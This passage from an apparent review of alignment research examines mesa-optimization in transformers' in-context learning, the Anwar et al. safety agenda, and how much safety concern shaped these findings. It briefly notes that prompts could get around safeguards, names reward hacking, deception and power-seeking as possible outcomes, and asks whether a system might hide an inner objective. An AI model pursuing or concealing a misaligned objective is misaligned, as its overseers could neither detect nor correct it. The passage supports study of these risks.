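None of them addresses whether the learned objective could differ from the intended one. The agenda comes closest in its subsection on mesa-optimization, which lists the mesa-objectives that transformers can support as a key unknown. A researcher could answer that by showing, for instance, that transformers can minimize absolute error as well as squared error, but would still not know which objective training selects or where it would conflict with what the designers wanted.

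Anwar and colleagues leave this question out even though their agenda is about safety, partly because of their stated preference for challenges that are "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)" and relevant to current and forthcoming models. They discuss goals elsewhere, in a challenge about language models that act as agents, where they list reward hacking, deception and power-seeking as possible results of goal-directedness.

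Their main worry about in-context learning is instead that a prompt could give a model dangerous abilities or get around its safeguards. They cite a 2024 proof by Petrov and colleagues that a fairly small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. No safety training could rule out a behaviour in such a model. The proof relies on weights set by hand and on unrealistically long prompts, so it may not apply to real models. A model like the one in the proof would be dangerous because anyone could redirect it, whereas a model with a misaligned mesa-objective would keep pursuing that objective even when the user wanted something else, so tests for one of these faults could easily miss the other.

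Two smaller exceptions, Olsson et al. and Deutch et al., remark briefly on mesa-optimizers. Because so few of these papers discuss what their results mean for alignment, other papers make the connection instead. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that several pressures make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems, and that safety measures built around the base objective may fail to cover the mesa-objective. It then cites studies of in-context learning as further work on the hypothesis. Those studies support the idea that a transformer can learn during its forward pass, but they are much weaker evidence that it optimizes for something its designers didn't intend. A reader of the governance paper could easily miss this difference.

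### What concern for safety added

Researchers would probably have made most of the central discoveries without any interest in alignment. The agents that learned bandit tasks in context appeared in 2016, three years before Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimization". Von Oswald and colleagues connect their regression result to work on learning to learn that goes back to 1987, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 work on fast weights, which a network changes while it runs. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues showed that fast weights are equivalent to linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that Akyürek and colleagues were investigating the same hypothesis in parallel, so it had probably become an obvious question to ask.

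The mesa-layer also draws on older work. Von Oswald and colleagues relate it to DeltaNet and to earlier network layers that solve optimization problems, and trace its recursive solution to work Gauss published in 1821. The layer takes its name, and perhaps some of its motivation, from the idea of mesa-optimization, but the mathematics already existed.

For other findings it's harder to say, because the two communities share people. Anwar led both the agenda and the study that attacked regression transformers with altered examples, which von Oswald co-authored. Langosco, who led the work on goal misgeneralization, and Jenner, who led the study of look-ahead in a chess network, also co-wrote the agenda. So did Lubana and Bigelow, who later worked on what determines whether networks memorize or generalize and on how quickly a prompt changes a model's persona. Anwar and colleagues say that many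 of the agenda's challenges should interest researchers who aren't primarily motivated by safety. Someone else might well have run several of these experiments for scientific reasons.

Concern for safety more clearly changed which questions researchers asked. Those interested in alignment asked what a capable agent would pursue when two goals that had always coincided no longer did, and experiments on goal misgeneralization gave an answer for agents that don't learn in context. They also asked whether an inner objective could be exchanged for another, whether it could last beyond a single input, and whether a system might have a reason to hide it. Someone who only wants to know how accurately a transformer fits a line has little reason to ask these questions. A regression experiment could test whether an inner objective can be exchanged, but the other two questions require a network that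 keeps some memory from one task to the next and can represent its own training.
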